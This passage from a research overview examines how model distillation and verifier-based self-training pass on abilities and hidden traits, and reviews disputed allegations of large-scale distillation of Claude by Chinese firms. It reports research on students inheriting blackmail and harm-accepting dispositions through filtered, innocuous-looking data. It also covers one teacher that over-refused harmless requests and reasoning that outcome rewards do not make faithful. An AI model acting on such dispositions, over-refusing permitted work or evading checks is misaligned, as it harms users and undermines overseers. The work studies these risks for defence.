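Traits can also pass through number sequences between different models, but much more weakly. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Llama student named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while a Qwen student trained on the same data did so in 57–80%.

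*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, using small Pythia models. The test was whether a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of runs passed, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% passed, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Shared starting weights therefore make a large difference but are not necessary.

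On-policy distillation transferred traits between different models much more easily, passing on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs. But a teacher's probabilities can reveal the preference directly, by making "bear" more likely wherever an animal might be mentioned. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the calculation, transfer from one Pythia model to a larger one almost disappeared.

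Traits pass between model families more readily through ordinary prose than through numbers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to risk harm to people for a business goal. Both versions answered the same science questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They fine-tuned students on these answers and tested the students on management decisions. The table shows how often each model avoided the harmful option.

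| Model | Harm-avoiding version or its student | Harm-accepting version or its student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, the teacher | 56.3% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a student | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Granite 4.1 8B, a student from IBM | 51.5% | 28.1% |

Most of the difference between the teachers passed to the students through text about science. The effect was weaker with Mistral teachers, and the Granite students hardly differed from each other. Tang and Yen traced part of the signal to about 2% of the tokens, where the two teachers would have written different words. Leaving these tokens out of training cut the gap between the Qwen students by 29% and between the Granite students by 59%.

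Traits that arise in ordinary development can spread in the same way. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines Gemini's tendencies to doubt that the year is 2026 and to resort to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The researchers took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet been trained as a chatbot and fine-tuned it on answers to 10,000 general prompts. It acquired both traits when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when models from other companies did. The two Gemini models have different starting weights, so the theorem does not explain the transfer.

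Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, found similar transfer between models from different companies. An NVIDIA model's blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26% after fine-tuning on answers from Google's Gemma 4. A Llama model trained on answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 denied about 35% of documented facts on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, up from 1% before training. This happened even after a filter had removed every answer on those subjects, only 4 out of 20,000. The transfer is not reliable, however, since a Qwen model trained on answers from the same Gemma teacher did not learn to blackmail.

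### What happens to safety training

A student can therefore become less honest or more willing to accept harm while its visible training data looks harmless. *Imprinting* found no consistent effect of the teacher on the student's refusals of dangerous requests, but the two versions of the teacher refused about equally often, so there was little difference to inherit.

*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* gives a clearer warning about relying on such tests. In this 2026 study, a teacher instructed to be evil produced training data unrelated to safety. As researchers trained the student on more of this data, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.0% to 33.7%, but it remained about as likely to begin its reply to a harmful request with a word such as "Sorry".

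Distillation can also weaken a student's refusals when nothing is wrong with the teacher. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that students with safety training became more likely to comply with harmful requests after distillation on harmless tasks. Distillation intended to improve safety can also reduce it. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used OpenAI's o1-mini as a teacher to help students resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini only 3.1% of the time, but its students became less safe. The study suggests that distillation magnified the teacher's small weaknesses, though another possible cause is that the students forgot their earlier safety training.

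A more capable teacher does not necessarily narrow the safety gap between teacher and student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that the gap did not follow the teacher's size or ability.

Other methods preserve safety better. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites recent work in which models learned safe behaviour through on-policy distillation with less loss of other abilities. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but the student learned the teacher's safety behaviour without becoming overcautious.

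AI companies sometimes warn that models distilled without permission lose the original's safeguards. There seems to be no direct test of this, and the indirect evidence suggests it depends on the data and the student. Someone who collects only answers about programming will get few examples of refusal, and training on those answers may weaken the student's existing tendency to refuse. But Gudibande and colleagues' student models did learn to decline toxic requests, as ChatGPT does. A company that distils its own model on harmless tasks faces the same risk, although it can more easily add examples of refusal from the original safety training.

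### Leaving unwanted knowledge behind

Distillation does not pass everything from teacher to student, which can be useful if the teacher has knowledge that its developer wants to remove. Unlearning methods train a model to stop using such knowledge, but they often only suppress it, and a little further training brings it back.

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, suppressed one skill in a teacher, such as understanding Korean, and trained a student with random starting weights to match the teacher's outputs. They then tried to reteach the skill to both teacher and student, and compared them with a model whose original training data had never included it. Distillation made the unlearning more robust because the student copied the suppressed behaviour without the underlying ability. The random starting weights matter because a student that began as a copy of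 the teacher would already contain the hidden knowledge.

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* proposes using distillation in a similar way to remove harmful aims from a model, or possibly to detect them. The experiments on blackmail and acceptance of harm are a reason for caution, because those dispositions passed to a student with different starting weights.

### What filters and records can catch

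Filters work on traits that leave recognisable signs in the data, and a better filter can find signs that an earlier one missed. Feng and colleagues examined a dataset from a teacher that favoured Catholicism, after an AI judge had removed every answer it flagged as revealing the preference. About one in 200 of the remaining answers contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". Students trained on a regenerated dataset, filtered by a different judge, named Catholicism about half as often as students trained on the original.

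But a trait can also lie in a pattern across thousands of harmless-looking answers, and no filter that reads one answer at a time can detect such a pattern. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping only how often each number had come first in its answers. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models but 5–36% in OLMo models.

Comparing whole datasets is more promising. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that a simple word-counting program could perfectly distinguish a biased teacher's filtered text from an unbiased model's. However, the researchers had both models' answers to the same prompts. The differences were also mostly in style, so they showed that the text came from a different model but not what was wrong with that model.

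Replacing suspect answers has worked better than deleting them. In Conmy's blackmail experiment, deleting the 4% of prompts that involved role-play left the blackmail rate at 26%, while having another model answer those prompts reduced it to 8.7%. Google DeepMind saw the same pattern. When the examples are deleted, the student apparently copies related behaviour from the rest of the teacher's text, whereas a replacement answer gives it a different behaviour to learn.

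With a record of which model wrote each answer, a developer can make such replacements, choose a teacher with different starting weights, or trace a trait back to its source. The developer cannot use the record to discover a trait that nobody has noticed in the teacher. The record also has to include every model that contributed to the text. Tang and Yen had other models rewrite their teachers' answers, and the students still inherited the original teacher's disposition, sometimes with an additional shift from the rewriting model.

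A dataset that proved harmless in one training run may not be harmless in the next. Feng and colleagues trained on the same numbers in different ways, and the results ranged from almost no transfer to a strong preference. Developers therefore also need to check the student itself. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, 2026) developed a method that reads a hidden preference from a trained model's weights, and it identified the right one in nearly every student they tested.

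## Training on a competitor's model without permission

In most distillation, a company uses its own large model to train smaller ones. Some developers also train on the outputs of other companies' models with permission, usually because the owner has published the weights under a licence that allows it. NVIDIA, for example, trained one of its teacher models on solutions generated by the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

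The dispute between American and Chinese AI companies is about closed models such as Claude and GPT, whose owners sell the models' answers but forbid customers to train competing models on those answers. According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, a Western developer may lawfully learn from the Chinese open model Kimi but not from GPT or Claude, even if Kimi itself was trained on their answers.

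### Terms of service and the law

OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without its permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A customer who ignores such terms breaks a contract, so the provider can close the account or sue. But distillation itself is not illegal, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne.

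Companies have seldom enforced these terms. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that American academics and open-model developers worried about the terms in 2022 and 2023. He knows of no action against any of the smaller developers.

It is less clear whether unauthorised distillation is also theft of intellectual property. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US officials warned that some of it could be. Chinese officials said they were open to acting in such cases but committed to nothing specific. Copyright is little help to AI companies, because US law does not protect text written entirely by a machine. Trade-secret law generally lets a company study a product it obtained honestly, so the use of false accounts may matter more in court than the training.

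US export controls don't clearly apply either. Kevin Wolf, a former official who oversaw them, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model over the internet "is not exporting the model". He mentioned a bill on remote access that might change the rules, but it was still in committee in June. The White House called the alleged copying unacceptable in an April memo, but the memo did not make it illegal.

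### The accusations

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Much of the traffic concerned programming and the use of software tools. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers.

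Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Its post does not include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and argues in the post that their campaigns strengthen the case for export controls on chips.

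Anthropic's later figures are much larger. In a June letter to two US senators, it attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) in September, and the US radio station WDEZ reported that the company now attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies.

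On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Citing the campaigns' scale and sophistication, they called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. But the scale of the campaigns doesn't show how much the collected data improved the companies' models.

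Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies allege that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot allegedly copied, though it is an open model that OpenAI released under a licence allowing such use.

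Reuters, which has no comparable stake in the dispute, reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. The government documents encourage distillation but do not tell companies to copy American models. The review shows that training on American models' outputs is widespread and that researchers often publish work that does it, but the projects reveal much less about how the companies trained their leading models.

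### The replies

Alibaba did not immediately respond to reporters in June, and neither did Moonshot or Z.AI in November. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), saying they had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a common practice and objected to American companies' "unfair terms". The ministry also pointed out that American companies distil Chinese models. NVIDIA's use of DeepSeek's solutions is an example, but the owner of an open model has usually given permission. Defending distillation in general does not answer the accusation that the Chinese companies broke their providers' terms.

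An earlier statement from China's Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), argues more specifically that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. The US agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Moonshot announced K3 on July 16. Five weeks is probably too short to pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion weights, but it is long enough to fine-tune one on new answers. So the timing is evidence against copying as the source of K3's basic abilities, but not as a source of late improvements.

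### How much text the exchanges could supply

Developers measure training data in tokens, so Anthropic's counts of exchanges have to be converted. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for programming tasks with long files in the prompt. However, a program that works in many steps usually resends the earlier text at each one, so the resulting totals may count the same text repeatedly. The table therefore also includes a lower assumption of 1,000 new tokens per exchange.

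| Company and date of Anthropic's report | Exchanges | Tokens at 1,000 each | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot, February | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax, February | 13 million | 13 billion | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| Alibaba, September | 151 million | 151 billion | 1,510 billion | 3,775 billion |

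The three companies in the February report together collected an estimated 17 billion to 414 billion tokens, roughly 1 to 20 times the 20 billion in the dataset used to fine-tune Olmo 3. Even the lowest estimate is about four times the amount of text that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. MiniMax and Moonshot collected nearly all of the tokens. Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next large model.

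These totals are closer to a ceiling than to the amount of useful training data. Some exchanges were used to grade answers or serve customers, and a careful developer discards many of the rest. Answers from a particular teacher can also make a student worse, as Lambert notes, so a company has to test which ones help.

### Learning without the teacher's probabilities

Customers of closed models usually receive only text, so they cannot train a student to match the teacher's probabilities or have the teacher score each token the student writes. One could object that training on text alone is therefore too inefficient to explain much of a rival's progress.

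Training on text alone is less efficient per answer, but R1's distilled models show that a student can still learn a great deal this way, and millions of answers make up for some of the missing information. A closed model can also grade the student's own answers, as DeepSeek allegedly had Claude do, although this usually gives one score per answer instead of one per token. Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek fed Claude's grades directly into a live reinforcement learning run, because its access was spread over so many accounts.

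Buying answers can also save computing power, which Chinese companies are short of. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use from one expensive query, since a team can keep a good answer and train on it many times.

### How much of the progress copying explains

According to a US official familiar with the Chengdu talks, the US government believes that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three sources is named, and both sides have an interest in their account, since the US government is trying to restrict Chinese AI development and people close to the developers have reason to credit the developers'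 own work.

Outside observers disagree too. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models. In written testimony to a US congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan called the campaigns serious but said that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent. He pointed to Chinese companies' published research as evidence of genuine innovation.

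*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (beren, 2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that copied answers help a model start solving a type of problem, but that the largest gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. That stage requires varied tasks, reliable checks and a lot of computation, none of which a competitor's answers directly supply. Zyphra trains on other models' answers, so its staff have both experience with the method and a reason to defend it.

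DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that a large model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning without starting from copied solutions. This is good evidence that copying isn't strictly necessary, though the web pages used in pre-training may already contain other models' reasoning. Copying can still save a lot of work. DeepSeek found that distilling R1 into a smaller model worked better than training the smaller model with reinforcement learning alone. A company would probably gain less from copying if its model were close to the teacher in size and ability.

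Reports from late 2026 suggest that tighter safeguards against distillation slowed two developers, Z.AI and Moonshot. Reuters reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) that Z.AI had missed its November target for GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards. Safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which began copying Google's and Meta's models instead, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*.

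If these accounts are right, copying mattered enough that losing some of it caused delays. But Z.AI still released another model, GLM-5.4, that month, and Moonshot seemed more worried about computing power. It expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centres.

The evidence therefore better supports treating copying as one factor among several than as the main one. It probably helps most when a competitor's model has a new skill, such as working through long programming tasks, that the copying company has not yet learned to train. Nobody has published a comparison of the same leading model trained with and without copied answers, so any estimate of copying's share of the progress is a guess.

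### Defences and their costs

AI companies can withhold the text that is most useful for training. OpenAI does not show its models' full reasoning by default, and Google stopped showing Gemini's, which Lambert thinks was probably for fear of distillation. Anyone copying these models then gets the answers without the detailed reasoning that models distilled from R1 learned from. Honest users also lose this reasoning, which could help them find mistakes. The protection is also incomplete, since both OpenAI and Anthropic say people linked to Moonshot tried to extract or reconstruct their models' hidden reasoning.

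Companies detect copying by looking for patterns across many requests, because a single prompt for expert data analysis is unremarkable. Tens of thousands of variations on that prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. Businesses that process large collections of documents also send many similar prompts, so a detector will sometimes flag honest customers. Anthropic has also strengthened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, which makes access slower or harder for some of the people those programmes were meant to help. In the February post, it gave no error rates for its detectors and no measure of how much copying the checks prevented.

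The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training. This could harm honest users more than the other defences, because a customer flagged by mistake would receive worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic says it is developing similar safeguards that would not affect legitimate customers, but it has not published results.

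A watermark, a slight statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, may help to prove copying later, though it does not prevent it. A student model can pick up faint patterns from its teacher's text, so a trace of the watermark could survive in the student. Rewriting the text or mixing it with other data would probably weaken the trace.

The reported delays at Z.AI and Moonshot are the best public sign that some of these defences work, though the reports rely on anonymous accounts and don't show which defence was responsible. Anthropic's figures suggest otherwise, since the traffic it attributed to Alibaba between May and July was about nine times the total in its February report. Better detection may explain part of that increase. Moonshot's turn to Google and Meta also suggests that one company's defences can shift the copying to another. A company could offer its best model only inside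 its own products, but it would lose the businesses that build on the model, and Lambert doubts that any leading developer will accept that.

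## Training on a model's own answers that pass an outside check

Developers can train a model on its own answers, even without a better model for it to learn from, as long as they have an outside way to check which answers are right. The model attempts a large set of problems, and developers use a verifier, such as an answer key or a test suite, to select the successful attempts. Training on these makes the model more likely to write similar answers. The improved model then tries the problems again.

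### Keeping the answers that turn out right

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this loop in *STaR* to teach a model to reason in writing. They started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and large sets of questions that had answers but no worked solutions. A few worked examples in the prompt got the model to write reasoning before each answer. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J only on the reasoning that led to a right answer, then used the new model to produce the next batch of reasoning. They started each round of fine-tuning from the original GPT-J to limit overfitting.

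On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt and 68.8% after this training. Fine-tuning on the right answers without any reasoning reached 60.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the score rose from 3.1% to 10.1%.

The loop stalled once the model stopped solving new problems, because the problems it failed to solve added nothing to the training text. So the researchers put the right answer in the prompt as a hint, had the model write reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. With hints, the model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about thirty times its size. The hints made little difference on GSM8K.

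*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) dropped the hints and relied on more attempts instead. In early tests, hints had produced many right answers with wrong reasoning. The method, ReST-EM, had Google's PaLM 2 models write 32 solutions to each of 7,500 contest maths problems and 64 programs for each of 2,342 programming tasks. The researchers kept at most ten right answers per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data.

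Accuracy on new maths problems rose by about 6 percentage points, mostly in the first round. The larger model reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many solutions, so repeating the loop helped a little. On programming, a second round made the models worse at new tasks, but they kept improving on the training tasks, probably because they overfit the small training set.

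The models also learned more from their own solutions than from solutions written by people, even when each set had one solution to each of the same 5,000 or so problems. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model's own solutions are easier to learn from because they are closer to what it would write anyway.

The new information in this loop comes from the verifier's choices. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analysed the effect in linear regression, where a model predicts a number. Suppose the right value is 10, and the model's answers scatter around 12 with a standard deviation of 3. A verifier that accepts anything within 1 of the right value keeps about a fifth of the answers, and these average about 10.1. Training on them removes most of the error. If the standard deviation is only 0.5, the verifier keeps about 2% of the answers and they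 average 10.8, so some randomness in the answers is useful.

Sheen and Zhou proved that if the check is strict enough relative to the scatter, and training updates the whole model, repeated rounds shrink the original error by a roughly constant factor each time. When training updates only part of the model, however, a very strict check can make the result worse because it leaves too few answers to learn from. The exact results may not hold for language models, but language models also depend on varied attempts and a supply of successful ones.

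### Learning from failures as well

STaR and ReST-EM discard failed attempts. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also uses them, to make similar answers less likely, and it updates the model after every batch so that new attempts come from a nearly current version. In the group-relative method that DeepSeek used, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

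advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

The advantage takes the place of the plain difference between reward and average reward in the basic update rule for reinforcement learning.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and two are right. The right attempts get a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. The table shows how the advantages change with the number of right attempts.

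| Right attempts out of eight | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The method reinforces a single success on a hard problem more strongly than a success on an easy one. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, the model learns nothing from the problem. The full method also limits how far a single batch can change the model's probabilities and adds a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model.

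*DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek tested this kind of training without any worked solutions. The company trained R1-Zero directly from a large pre-trained model, skipping the usual fine-tuning on examples because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would restrict what the model tried. The reward had two equally weighted parts, neither of which scored the content of the reasoning. One was for a right answer, which a program checked against the known answer or by running the model's code on tests. The other was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the correct markers.

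Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at 32 problems, for a total of over five million attempts. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% with a majority vote among several answers. Early accounts such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) give 71.0% instead of 77.9%. The answers grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length, and the model increasingly checked its steps and tried other approaches. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in training, accuracy and length both jumped, so part of the improvement came from using more computation on each answer.

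### Why the starting ability matters

R1-Zero began with a model that could already solve some contest problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts, 16 attempts have an 81% chance of including at least one success. At 0.1%, the chance is less than 2%, and the model would need about 700 attempts for an even chance. A group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal for the group-relative method, so a problem can stay in the training set for thousands of steps without teaching the model anything. STaR had the same weakness. Zelikman and colleagues could not get the loop started with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on addition.

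Training on easier problems can help a model learn to solve harder ones. Without hints, GPT-J generally did badly at adding numbers of a given length until it did well with numbers one digit shorter. A model that solves almost none of the harder problems at the start of training may therefore still learn to solve them if the training set includes suitable intermediate problems.

### Does the training create new ability?

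Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models to solve new kinds of problems or only makes them more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. Much of the dispute rests on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. A model can improve at pass@1 and get worse at pass@256, as in this example with two problems:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
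|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) solved more problems than the base models they started from when given one attempt or a few, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell steadily.

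The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model could solve. For two of these problems, the researchers measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, and found that the answers were typical of what the base model often wrote. They concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model find good answers more efficiently but keeps it within the base model's limits. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model however many attempts each was given, so a teacher can apparently supply methods that the student lacks.

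Some later experiments also found that the problems a model solved after training were ones it could already solve given enough attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved, so the developers cancelled a longer training run.

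With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as a success only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had tested the same trained model and found that its base model overtook it given enough attempts.

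The stricter measure relied on an 8-billion-weight model to judge the reasoning, and more attempts give that model more chances to accept a bad argument. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading the base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems it solved. They found correct reasoning for five of the six problems they could assess. They also saw the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Guessing probably inflates the base models' scores on some maths tests, but it does not explain the whole pattern.

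*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a measure that needs no judge. It counts a problem as solved only if at least a chosen share of the answers, such as one in ten, are right. This excludes most guesses, but also genuine solutions that a model rarely finds, which are the ones in dispute.

The models in these comparisons may also have had too little training, or the wrong kind. ProRL (2025) uses more training steps, a wider range of tasks and periodic resets of the reference model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL extended what the model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar types of problem, but not on others. The developers who cancelled their longer run had not tried ProRL, and they note that their result doesn't show whether it would have helped.

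Models may also have more to learn from tasks with many steps. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to work as an agent on knowledge tasks, and the trained model's best result in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in sixteen. The base model might still overtake it with more attempts, since Yue and colleagues often saw this happen only after a hundred or more.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fall in pass@256, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts, can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably high enough that it would almost certainly solve the problem in 256. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it concentrates the model's probability on the solutions it already produces most often. In the paper's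 experiment with a 7-billion-weight model, passes 5 to 20 through the training set raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

During the same training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. The researchers then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Their version of RLVR gives wrong answers a negative reward, so the model can learn to avoid them even when every attempt fails. Training only on these problems raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests. The loss of variety therefore seems to depend partly on which problems the model trains on, and developers can reduce it by stopping earlier or skipping problems that the model has already solved.

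In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones it could barely solve or just failed to solve. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 of these, and the first model trained on them before going through ordinary RLVR. Three rounds of this raised average pass@256 across five models by 9.8 percentage points, while RLVR without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed a test problem 256 times, but they failed 38 problems that the base models had solved.

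A teacher supplied some of the solutions, so this is evidence that a little distillation can give RLVR a starting point, but not that a model can extend its own limits unaided. Some of the starting scores also look too low. One of the five models solved no AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt and 16.7% in 256 attempts, although DeepSeek has reported 86% for it on the same test. A limit on answer length may have cut off its reasoning, in which case part of the gain could come from learning to finish sooner.

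These measurements cannot prove that a base model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time will fail 256 times in a row in about 28% of trials. A language model also gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in the strictest sense every solution is already "in" the base model. It is more useful to ask whether the base model would find the solution in a realistic number of attempts. GPT-J's progress from short sums to longer ones suggests that training could make this possible in stages, with each stage making correct answers at the next likely enough to appear.

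Current evidence suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly makes small and medium-sized models more reliable at what they can already do. Longer training and better-chosen problems sometimes extend their abilities, though the clearest gain, in the curriculum study, depended on a teacher. Greater reliability is very useful in practice, because a user usually sees one answer and cannot pick the right one out of 256 samples.

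### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A verifier that checks only the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach it. STaR's multiple-choice questions had five options each, so a random guess was right a fifth of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues made the model's attempts more random to get more correct answers, more of those answers came with faulty reasoning. On addition problems, the written working gradually became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

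Wen and colleagues worked out when training on answers alone should still favour sound reasoning. Let c be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives a right answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With a large group of attempts, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −c(α − β) / σ

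Training makes sound reasoning more common as long as sound reasoning reaches the right answer at a higher rate (α) than poor reasoning does (β). If the two rates are equal, training doesn't tend to improve the reasoning.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much a model's answers depend on its reasoning across 40 puzzle-like tasks. They cut the reasoning off at different points and checked how much the probability of the final answer changed. If it hardly changed, the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote the reasoning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improved accuracy overall, but on 19 of the tasks the answer came to depend less on the reasoning. On 17, a second model became less able to work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

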